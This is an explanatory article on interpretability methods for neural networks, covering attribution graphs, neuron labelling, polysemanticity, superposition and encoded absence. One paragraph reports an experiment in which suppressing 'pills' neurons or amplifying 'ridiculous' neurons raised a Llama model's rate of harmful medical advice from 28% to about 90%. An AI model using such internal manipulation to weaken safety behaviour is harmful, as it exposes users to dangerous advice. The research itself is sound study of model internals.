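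The same backward pass can explain a channel in terms of the channels below it. In VGG16, researchers labelled one channel "animal on branch". For a picture of a bee-eater, that channel's relevance came from lower channels that they associated with horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

### Ranking example images by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues also introduce a method they call Relevance Maximization, which selects the images on which a channel has the most relevance for a class, rather than those that activate it most, as the channel's examples. An image that activates the channel strongly ranks low if the activation had little effect on the class score. Because the ranking depends on the class, one channel can have several sets of examples.

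The main example is a VGG16 model that had learned to use a watermark, faint white lettering printed over many ImageNet photographs, as evidence for the class "safe". The images that most strongly activated the responsible channels suggested that these channels respond to white strokes. The images in which the channels had the highest relevance showed that the model mainly used them to detect written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels lowered the model's confidence, but it could still recognise the safe from other features.

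A search for other classes that depend on channel 361, one of these channels, found more watermarked photographs in classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". The model also used the channel for a puma's whiskers and for spiders' webs. Deleting the channel would therefore remove useful evidence along with the watermark.

Relevance can also distinguish channels that look redundant in their activation maps. Four channels in a version of VGG16 all activated on buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two that represented round buttons had positive relevance, while one that represented keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but high relevance for "typewriter keyboard".

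Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the method helps people. They fine-tuned two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. They recruited 25 participants online for each explanation method, showed them explanations for images with the border, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
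|---|---|---|
| CRP maps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse map from a convolutional layer | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the integrated gradients maps were almost useless for this task, although the people who saw them were the most confident in their answers. Participants rated CRP as the least clear explanation. CRP's advantage is large, but its group saw example images as well as maps, so the study doesn't show how much each helped. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, and someone checking a new model would not.

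### Graphs in which every unit is a target

While CRP follows one channel at a time, an attribution graph covers many units by making each a target in turn. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, replaces each layer of neurons with a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the layer's computation with a larger set of features, few of which are active at a time. The active features are the graph's nodes, and an edge shows how much one feature contributed to a later one.

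To make the edges simple, the method holds some parts of the computation fixed at their values for the prompt. The most important is attention, the mechanism that copies information from one token to another. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and adds up the information from those tokens in proportion. With the weights fixed, a feature's pre-activation is a plain weighted sum of the features before it:

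$$z_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t} + \text{constant}$$

The edge from $s$ to $t$ is the term $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The gradient between two features no longer varies along a path, so the averaging problem in the one-neuron example doesn't arise.

However, the graph leaves out any influence on the parts held fixed. Suppose an attention head copies a value of 5 with a weight of 0.8, so that 4 arrives. The graph attributes all 4 to the source token. If the weight would have been only 0.1 without some other word in the prompt, that word added 3.5 to the result, but the graph attributes none of this to it.

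*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this omission made the original graphs useless for many prompts. One prompt begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes it with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the predicted one, which shows that the model copied the name but not how the model found it.

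### Explaining where attention goes

Their extension attributes the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax that turns scores into weights, a head's score is a product of two lists of numbers, one from the token that is looking and one from the token it looks at. If we write each list as a sum of features, the product splits into pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\,\big(u_a^\top W_{QK}\,u_b\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

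Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the activations of features at the two tokens, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name used two heuristics: they attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, only for these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention. This suggests that later heads normally compensate for the loss.

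For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the original graph had an edge from the letter B to the answer "B". The extension showed that attention heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active on its tokens.

The extension also requires identifying which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing sparse autoencoders after every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But the edges that pass through ordinary neurons are then no longer linear, and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The scores are also incomplete, because tokens compete for a head's attention. A token can get a large weight because the others had low scores, and finding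 such cases still takes manual inspection.

### Do the nodes have to be sparse features?

Most attribution graphs use learned features because researchers expected neurons to be too numerous and too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons need larger graphs than learned features do. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a benchmark of four sentence templates that test subject–verb agreement. They ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 others. To test a group of units, they replaced every other unit's value with its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

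Earlier comparisons had used the output of each neuron layer, after a matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, where the nonlinear function gives the layer natural axes. This change alone made the necessary groups of neurons about 100 times smaller. Sparse autoencoder features still did slightly better when the ranking used integrated gradients.

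A method called RelP closed the gap. It is a form of activation × gradient that computes the gradient in a simplified version of the model, with parts of each nonlinear operation held fixed. Llama's neurons use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ again lies between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, the function's value is about 1.76, but its true gradient times $x$ is too high, at about 2.18. If we hold $\sigma(2)$ fixed, the gradient is about 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly the function's value. When the model multiplies two numbers together, RelP halves both gradients, because each factor would otherwise get the whole product as its attribution.

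About 200 neurons selected with RelP preserved the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and replacing them with their average values removed it almost completely. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two neurons. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this test. The tests ran on the original model, so the simplified version of the model affected only the ranking of neurons.

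For the edges, Arora and colleagues divide a neuron's share of the output among the neurons that feed into it:

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathrm{RelP}_{s \to t}}{v_t}\,\mathrm{RelP}_t$$

where $v_t$ is the activation of the target neuron $t$. This is the proportional split that failed for the one-neuron network. It causes no inconsistency here because the gradients in the simplified model are fixed, but it inherits whatever the simplification leaves out. In particular, these graphs also hold attention fixed, so they have the same gap as the original transcoder graphs.

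The result weakens the case for learned features, which take extra training and only approximate the model they describe. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results. But the benchmark covers one simple grammatical rule, and a small group of neurons can still be hard to interpret if each responds to several unrelated things.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for "the capital of the state containing Dallas". They traced 257 neurons and sorted 23 by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched the groups that researchers at Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions in the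 dataset. The "state" group had no effect on the top answer. The 23 neurons were those with the most meaningful descriptions, so they are weak evidence of how easy the other 234 are to interpret.

### Sorting and labelling the neurons automatically

Choosing and naming groups by hand is slow, and researchers may see the meanings they hope to find. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, automates both steps. For each prompt, it gives every neuron in the graph one list of attributions to the input tokens and another of contributions to each likely next word. For $h_2$ in the small network, these lists would be (−2, 3) and −2.

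Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. ADAG sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore have a combined similarity of zero. With 16 groups on the capitals questions, 0.1% of pairs within ADAG's groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

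A language model then writes a description of each group. Another model predicts the group's numbers from the description alone, and ADAG scores the description by how well the predictions correlate with the actual numbers. On the groups that people had chosen for the Dallas question, ADAG's descriptions of the input side scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for a human expert's. On the output side, ADAG's scored 0.81, against 0.65 for the expert's. ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts for each group, which gave it an advantage.

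The two lists also show why the usual practice of looking at the text around a neuron's strongest activations can mislead. Arora and colleagues attributed 128 randomly chosen neurons in each layer to the preceding tokens. The last eight tokens were enough to explain the activation only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to an output word was at an earlier token than the one from which the model predicted that word.

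On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups one at a time had little effect.

The most practical test used a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry and has five pills left over. The model gave harmful answers in 28% of 50 attempts. When the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" and normally steer the model towards safety, harmful answers rose to 88%. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised them to 90%. Both changes also did some general damage to the model, as incoherent answers rose from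 5% to 21% in the first case and to 13% in the second. Even so, the graph showed that two words in the prompt pushed the model in opposite directions, which a description of either group alone would not have revealed.

### Contributions over a whole dataset

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for patterns in how neurons contribute across many inputs, rather than making a graph for each prompt. For each of 50,000 images, they used integrated gradients to divide the top class score of ResNet-50, an image classifier, among the neurons of a layer, then added up the shares within each channel.

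At every layer, fewer channels contributed substantially than were active. In early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions usually had large negative ones at others. This pattern weakened in later layers. Activations can't show this mix of positive and negative values because ReLU outputs are never negative.

Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions rather than on activations, as earlier work had done. Each unit, which they call a mode, represents a set of channels that tend to contribute together. These modes matched image classes better than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers. They were also more useful for choosing interventions. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow", greatly reduced the model's ability to recognise these spiders and left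 other classes mostly unaffected. The modes come from positive contributions only, so they don't describe channels that lower the score.

To trace a mode back to the image, the researchers multiply the output's gradient with respect to each chosen neuron by the neuron's gradient with respect to each pixel, then by the pixel's value. Two modes linked to violins picked out shiny wood and hands, and similar things in pictures of other classes. These maps use only the gradients at the image itself, rather than an average along a path. For the one-neuron network above, this gives (0, 2), which adds up to 2, although the neuron contributed only 1 to the output. The maps are a reasonable guide to where the evidence is, but a poor measure of how much each part contributed.

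### A hypothesis about the retina

The method has roots in neuroscience, where researchers often explain a network to learn about the brain. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, studied a small network trained to predict how cells in a salamander's retina respond to films of natural scenes. The network also reproduced a puzzling effect absent from its training data. When a regular series of flashes stops, the retina's output cells fire a burst at about the time they would have responded to the next flash.

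Tanaka and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide the predicted firing rate among the 10,368 units of the first hidden layer. Each unit's share is its response to the stimulus multiplied by an effective weight, the average gradient of the firing rate with respect to that unit. The units' pre-activations are weighted sums of the stimulus, so their gradients with respect to the stimulus are constant. This is one of the conditions under which the two-step procedure is exact, so each unit's share could be traced back to the stimulus without error.

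The flashes covered the whole field of view evenly, so all units in a channel had the same response, and the attributions reduced to one for each of the eight channels. Three channels were enough to reproduce the main features of the effect. One responds to darkening and two to brightening. One of the brightening channels peaks early and is active only when the flashes are fast, while the other peaks later and is active at any speed. Together they shift the peak of the burst to match the rhythm.

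The three-channel explanation improves on two earlier ones. One required retinal cells to adapt their own rhythm to the flashes, but recordings have since contradicted this. The other reproduced a shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak. The three-channel explanation is still a hypothesis about the retina, because the attribution shows only how the network produces the effect.

Melander and colleagues later applied their own method to models of this kind. They found that the visual pattern driving a cell ranged from a simple spot with a contrasting surround to oriented or textured patterns, changing from moment to moment with the combination of active modes.

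### What game-playing agents rely on

The two-step procedure can also reveal a weakness that a network's performance doesn't show. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that learn to play video games by trial and error. They used LRP to divide the network's output among the neurons of its last hidden layer and kept the neurons that accounted for 90% of the relevance. They then traced each of these neurons back to the screen, weighted the resulting map by the neuron's relevance, and added up the results for each object in the game.

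In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms ended up with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar scores despite this difference.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

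They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Some of the agents' relevance still fell on this ball. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it usually went for the rewarded one but sometimes chased the other. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences. Because the method adds the neurons' maps together, it shows which objects the agents used but not whether separate neurons tracked the two balls.

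## Working out what a neuron responds to

A label such as "wheel detector" summarises many attribution maps. A single map shows only which parts of one input raised or lowered the neuron's value. To find a label, we choose inputs on which the neuron is active, make a map for each one, look for what the highlighted parts have in common, and name that common feature. We can go wrong at any of these steps, and the label may still look convincing because every map is accurate.

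### The same activation from different causes

Take neuron $h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$ from the small network, with baseline (0, 0), on two inputs:

| Input | Activation of $h_1$ | Attribution to $x_1, x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) |
| (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 4) |

The same activation has a different cause in each case. Suppose $x_1$ measures how much wheel there is in a photograph and $x_2$ how much dog. The photographs that activate $h_1$ most would include both cars and dogs. The maps would show which of the two caused each activation, which can't be determined from the activation alone. But someone who attributed $h_1$ only on photographs of cars would call it a wheel detector, and every map would be consistent with that label.

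Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Whether features are related is a human judgement. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were the left and right halves of a wheel, the arithmetic would be identical and "wheel" would be a good label. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that splits neuron descriptions into separate meanings, found three meanings for one neuron in the fifth layer of a Llama model: accessing a field or attribute, keywords such as "Select", and function names with their parameters. All three occur in program code, so a reader might reasonably count them as one.

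*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) separates a neuron's meanings by how strongly each concept activates it. This works if wheels usually produce activations near 8 and dogs near 3. The method can't separate the two inputs in the table, because both produce 4.

### More features than neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can arise in small networks. In one example, a network had to represent five features with two numbers, followed by a ReLU. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all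 five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the first of the two numbers happens to lie along feature 1, it responds to the features as follows:

| Feature present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

This number has no single meaning. The features also interfere with one another. When only feature 1 is present, reading the layer along the direction of feature 2 gives 0.31 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes this false signal but weakens the true ones. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the false signal for feature 2 doubles to 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely present together.

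A layer of $n$ neurons has only $n$ directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

Features in superposition are rarely present together, so a typical image contains only one of the features that drive a polysemantic neuron. The neuron's attribution map for that image will clearly highlight that one feature. We would therefore expect a clean map whether the neuron responds to one feature or several.

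Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures. A function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Superposition works against this alignment, because the network represents more features than it has neurons. In their toy networks, some neurons had one meaning and others had several. They report that neurons with a clear meaning seem rare in large language models, but say it is very unclear how far the toy results generalise.

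A polysemantic neuron does not prove that its layer has too few neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues showing that random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron, and that some of these collisions persist even when there are more neurons than features.

### Random directions look meaningful too

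An older experiment casts doubt on labels based on a neuron's most activating inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched a set of images that the network had not trained on for those that maximise

$$\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer and $v$ is a direction. To study a single unit, they set $v$ to 1 for that unit and 0 for the others. They then repeated the search with random directions.

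With handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for AlexNet, an image classifier trained on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the whole space of a layer's activations, rather than its individual units, carries the meaning.

The experiment relied on judging images by eye, and the paper shows only a few rows of them, so the results don't establish that units and random directions are equally meaningful. They do show that a coherent set of top images is weak evidence for a unit's label. Similar images tend to produce similar activations, so the images that score highest in almost any direction will have something in common.

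More systematic comparisons support interpreting single units. Network dissection compares the regions where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled with concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used it to find units that match the concept "tree" in networks that classify or generate scenes, although the networks were not taught that concept. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier evidence that units match concepts more closely than random directions do. This is plausible for layers with a ReLU, which have natural axes, but it doesn't support labelling single units of an encoder whose axes are arbitrary.

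### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

Attribution can help to separate a neuron's meanings. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that a neuron with several meanings receives each one from different neurons in the layer below. For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, they attribute its activation $A$ to the lower neurons with activation × gradient:

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial a_i}$$

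where $a_i$ is the activation of lower neuron $i$. This produces one list of attributions per image. They sort the lists into clusters with k-means and treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the cluster whose centre is closest to its own list. For $h_1$ the layer below is the input, so the two examples in the first table give the lists (4, 0) and (0, 4), which fall into different clusters.

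In the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, this procedure split some neurons into two meanings, such as "lipstick" and "boar". Other neurons seemed to have one meaning, such as lines or the structure of coral.

Dreyer and colleagues compared this with clustering the images by the activations of the whole layer. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to measure how similar the crops in each cluster were. The crops were more similar when the images were clustered by attribution. Activations reflect everything in the image, including things that don't affect the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images had very different activations because some contained aeroplanes and others boats.

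K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, so getting two clusters for a neuron does not show that it has two meanings. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) addresses this by comparing the clusters with what chance would produce. Its index multiplies three scores, which measure how well the clusters separate, how well they match labelled categories, and how much their meanings differ according to CLIP. In ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than earlier ones, which suggests that neurons near the output are more likely to have several nameable meanings.

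*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering method that infers the number of clusters from the data. It also turns the clusters into real units by dividing the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits. Each weight goes to the cluster or clusters in which it clearly matters most. If no group of clusters stands out, the weight is split equally among all the subunits.

For $h_1$, one subunit would receive the weight on $x_1$ and the other the weight on $x_2$:

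$$2x_1 + x_2 = \underbrace{2x_1}_{\text{wheel}} + \underbrace{x_2}_{\text{dog}}$$

At (2, 1) the subunits are 4 and 1, which add up to the pre-activation of 5. The subunits always add up to the original pre-activation, so the split never changes the network's output. In DINOv2, an image encoder, splitting neurons with mixed top images produced subunits whose top images were more coherent. A whole layer of subunits is harder to interpret, because different neurons may produce subunits with the same meaning, and because subunits can be negative and are rarely exactly zero.

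Both methods fail if the layer below already mixes the meanings. Suppose a single neuron in that layer responds to both wheels and dogs and supplies all of the upper neuron's activation. The list of attributions then has the same pattern for wheels as for dogs, so no clustering method can separate them. Attributions to earlier layers or to the pixels may still differ.

### The dataset can decide the label

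A label also depends on which inputs we search. If every input in a dataset had $x_2 = 0$, we would conclude that $h_1$ responds only to $x_1$, and more examples from that dataset would not correct the mistake.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and Yuan, 2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT, a language model, can suggest different patterns in different datasets. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 suggested that it responds to song titles. In a dataset of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top sentences were unrelated to song titles. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), people who annotated the top sentences found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

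Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representations and to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English. According to the survey, sentences from the same dataset also tend to form clusters in BERT's representations. The top sentences for a neuron may therefore come from the part of a cluster that lies furthest in the neuron's direction, and a pattern they share may be a property of that part of the dataset rather than of the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets.

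Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that help to predict a particular next token, and argues that they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a large mixed collection of text. But the paper concedes that a neuron could still be misread if its highest activations occur only in one type of text.

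Attribution solves only part of this problem. It can show that a neuron responded to one word in a long sentence rather than to the sentence's topic, but not how the neuron would respond to sentences missing from the dataset. Ranking examples by relevance to an output, as Achtibat and colleagues do, has the same limit.

### Synthetic images

Activation maximisation seems to avoid the choice of a dataset, because it creates an input instead of searching for one. The search can leave the range of real inputs, however, where the neuron may behave differently. Consider a neuron in a deeper layer:

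$$h = \max(0,\ 2x_1) + 10\max(0,\ x_2 - 4)$$

If neither input exceeds 4 in real data, this neuron depends only on $x_1$ on that data. But if we search all inputs of length 6 for the one that maximises $h$, we get about (1.2, 5.9), where $h$ is about 21, compared with 12 at (6, 0). This synthetic input would lead us to label the neuron an $x_2$ detector, which is wrong for every real input. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to any real input would attribute the whole activation to $x_1$.

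Someone could add such a term on purpose. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that synthetic visualisations are unreliable because people can manipulate them without changing how the network treats natural images. These visualisations are still useful for forming hypotheses about a neuron, but any label based on them needs support from real inputs.

### Neurons that respond to what is missing

Even a large and varied set of top examples has a blind spot. Neuron $h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_2 - x_1)$ is most active when $x_1$ is low, so the inputs that activate it most are those in which $x_1$ is missing. These are the inputs that we would normally choose to explain, and they give $x_1$ no attribution:

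| Input | Activation of $h_2$ | Attribution to $x_1, x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 3) |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (−2, 3) |

The second row shows that $h_2$ responds to $x_2$ when $x_1$ is absent. We would call it simply an $x_2$ detector if we had only the first row.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron $f$ encodes the absence of a concept in an input $x$ if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

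$$f([x,\ C = 1]) < f([x,\ C = 0])$$

where $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. To build such a neuron, a network needs a negative weight from something that detects the concept, and a source of activation for that weight to reduce. The source may be another concept, such as $x_2$ here, or the neuron's bias.

Hesse and colleagues first tested attribution on a small motion-detecting network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew the right explanation. The network copies a circuit that biologists use to describe how fruit flies see motion. Its first layer compares two frames of a film and detects movement in each direction. One output subtracts right-to-left movement from left-to-right movement, and the other averages the two.

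They applied integrated gradients to the first output on a film with left-to-right movement. The map highlighted that movement but did not show that right-to-left movement would suppress the output. The same was true of the image patches that activated the output most. When they attributed the output on a film with movement in both directions, the right-to-left movement received negative attribution. They call this non-target attribution because it explains a class score or neuron on inputs that we would not normally choose for it.

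Hesse and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classification head, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The figures for ViT-B/16, a classifier that uses attention, come from a different measure, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

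| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the channel most | Patch that activates the channel least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random patch shows how much of the drop comes from covering a corner of the picture. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches lowered the activation far more than the random patch did. The suppression was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. In ResNet-50 it was strong in the first and last blocks and weaker in between.

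These counts show that suppression is normal, but the definition is broad. Almost any neuron with negative weights will have some pattern that lowers its activation, and a significant effect may be small. An encoded absence becomes informative when we can name the concept and see why encoding its absence would help. Hesse and colleagues give three examples from ResNet-50 in which a channel responds to one class and features of a similar class suppress it. One channel was important for recognising Border collies, and patterns from Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it. They chose the image patches for these examples by hand, so the channels may behave less consistently than the examples suggest.

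Ignoring absences can leave a bias in place. In one collection of skin lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues made a version in which every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did. They trained classifiers with a penalty on any attribution inside the patch. One form of the penalty used only the attribution map for the correct class, "benign", while the other also used the map for "malignant" on the same images.

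| Training | Accuracy, patches on benign images | Accuracy, patches on malignant images | Accuracy, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty on the "benign" map | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Penalty on both maps | 89% | 59% | 81% |

With the first penalty, the patch no longer counted as strong evidence for "benign", but its absence still counted as evidence for "malignant". Penalising both maps reduced this effect, and accuracy on images without patches matched that of a model trained on unbiased images. The best model still correctly classified only 43% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one. Much of the bias therefore remains, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that it is largely gone.

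The experiment used attribution to explain class scores, but the remedy is the same for a hidden neuron. We should also attribute the neuron on inputs that contain whatever suppresses it. These inputs are easier to find if we first look at the patches or images that activate the neuron least. We can then compute maps only for inputs with similar content.

The pre-activation is better for these maps because a strongly suppressed neuron may be inactive, in which case its activation would give a blank map, as happened with $h_3$. Negative attributions can also be noise, so Hesse and colleagues recommend combining them with the search for the inputs that activate the neuron least.

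### A map shows where, not what

Suppose we avoid all these problems and find that a neuron's maps consistently highlight the edges of a shape. The neuron may be measuring the shape's position, size or orientation, since all three depend on the edges.

Crabbé and van der Schaar encountered this problem with disentangled autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Disentangled autoencoders have an extra training objective that encourages each number, or latent unit, to follow a single factor, such as the size of a shape. A setting called β controls the weight of this objective. If each unit followed one factor, we might expect its maps to be easy to interpret and different from the other units' maps.

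They trained 120 autoencoders with three latent units each on handwritten digits, and 120 with six latent units each on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes. They used two training methods and three values of β. They computed a gradient SHAP map for every unit and measured the correlation between the maps of different units. If disentanglement separated the maps, this correlation should have fallen as β rose.

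As β increased, the similarity of the maps fell only slightly for the digits (Spearman rank correlation −.15) and rose for dSprites (.43). Individual maps were also inconsistent. One unit's map highlighted the inside of a square in one image but only the edges in a similar image.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that separate factors need not depend on separate pixels. For example, suppose one neuron adds two pixels and another subtracts the second from the first. For pixel values (2, 1) and a zero baseline, their attributions are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Many ways of drawing attribution maps ignore the signs, which makes the two maps identical even though one neuron measures brightness and the other contrast.

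To tell such neurons apart, we have to change one factor at a time and watch the activation. Moving a shape without resizing it should change a position unit's activation but not a size unit's. Even when the units' maps are hard to interpret by eye, they may contain values of opposite sign that cancel when we add the maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore go too far when they also conclude that adding the maps loses no interpretable information about each unit.

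### Neurons with a clear role

Some neurons have a role that is easy to describe. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* identifies one in GPT-2 Large that promotes the word "an". The paper uses activation patching, which runs the model on a prompt that should continue with "a", but gives one neuron the activation it had on a prompt that should continue with "an". Patching neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the two words' scores. Patching the whole layer recovered 49%, so the other neurons in that layer added nothing overall.

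The neuron's activation also correlates with how strongly the model predicts "an", and the tokens that activate it most in a large dataset come just before "an". *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) found the same neuron with a different measure, which ranked it at about the 99.8th percentile of its layer on a prompt about picking an apple.

The "an" neuron is easy to understand from its effect on the output, but it might be much harder to understand from its input. "An" can come before "apple", "hour" or "elephant", and the earlier words that predict each of them have little in common. Attribution maps might therefore highlight something different in every sentence and make the neuron look polysemantic.

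Other language-model neurons also have clear roles:

- *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* compares five GPT-2 models that started training from different random weights. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and these usually had clear interpretations.
- Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that many neurons in the early layers of OPT, another family of language models, detect particular tokens or short sequences of tokens.
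- Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe "entropy neurons", which scale down the scores of all possible next words and so make the model less confident.

Asking what a neuron responds to is the right start for a token detector, and an attribution map may answer the question in full, but it is the wrong start for an entropy neuron, whose role is to change the model's confidence. These examples, and the small circuits of neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama, are good reasons not to dismiss single neurons, but these neurons are not typical. Researchers went looking for the 1–5% of neurons that recur between GPT-2 models, which are the ones most likely to be interpretable.

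### Are sparse autoencoders better?

The features of sparse autoencoders are the most common alternative to neurons. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many of the features found so far are substantially more monosemantic (closer to having one meaning) than neurons, and that some have been shown to affect a model's behaviour. But a sparse autoencoder only approximates the layer it describes, so its features may leave out something the model uses.

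Bağcı and colleagues measured this loss on DINOv2. They replaced a layer's values with each method's reconstruction and tested how well a classifier could still recognise the images. They also measured how similar a unit's top examples were to one another, using the model's own representations.

| Units | Similarity of top examples | Variation preserved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
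| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
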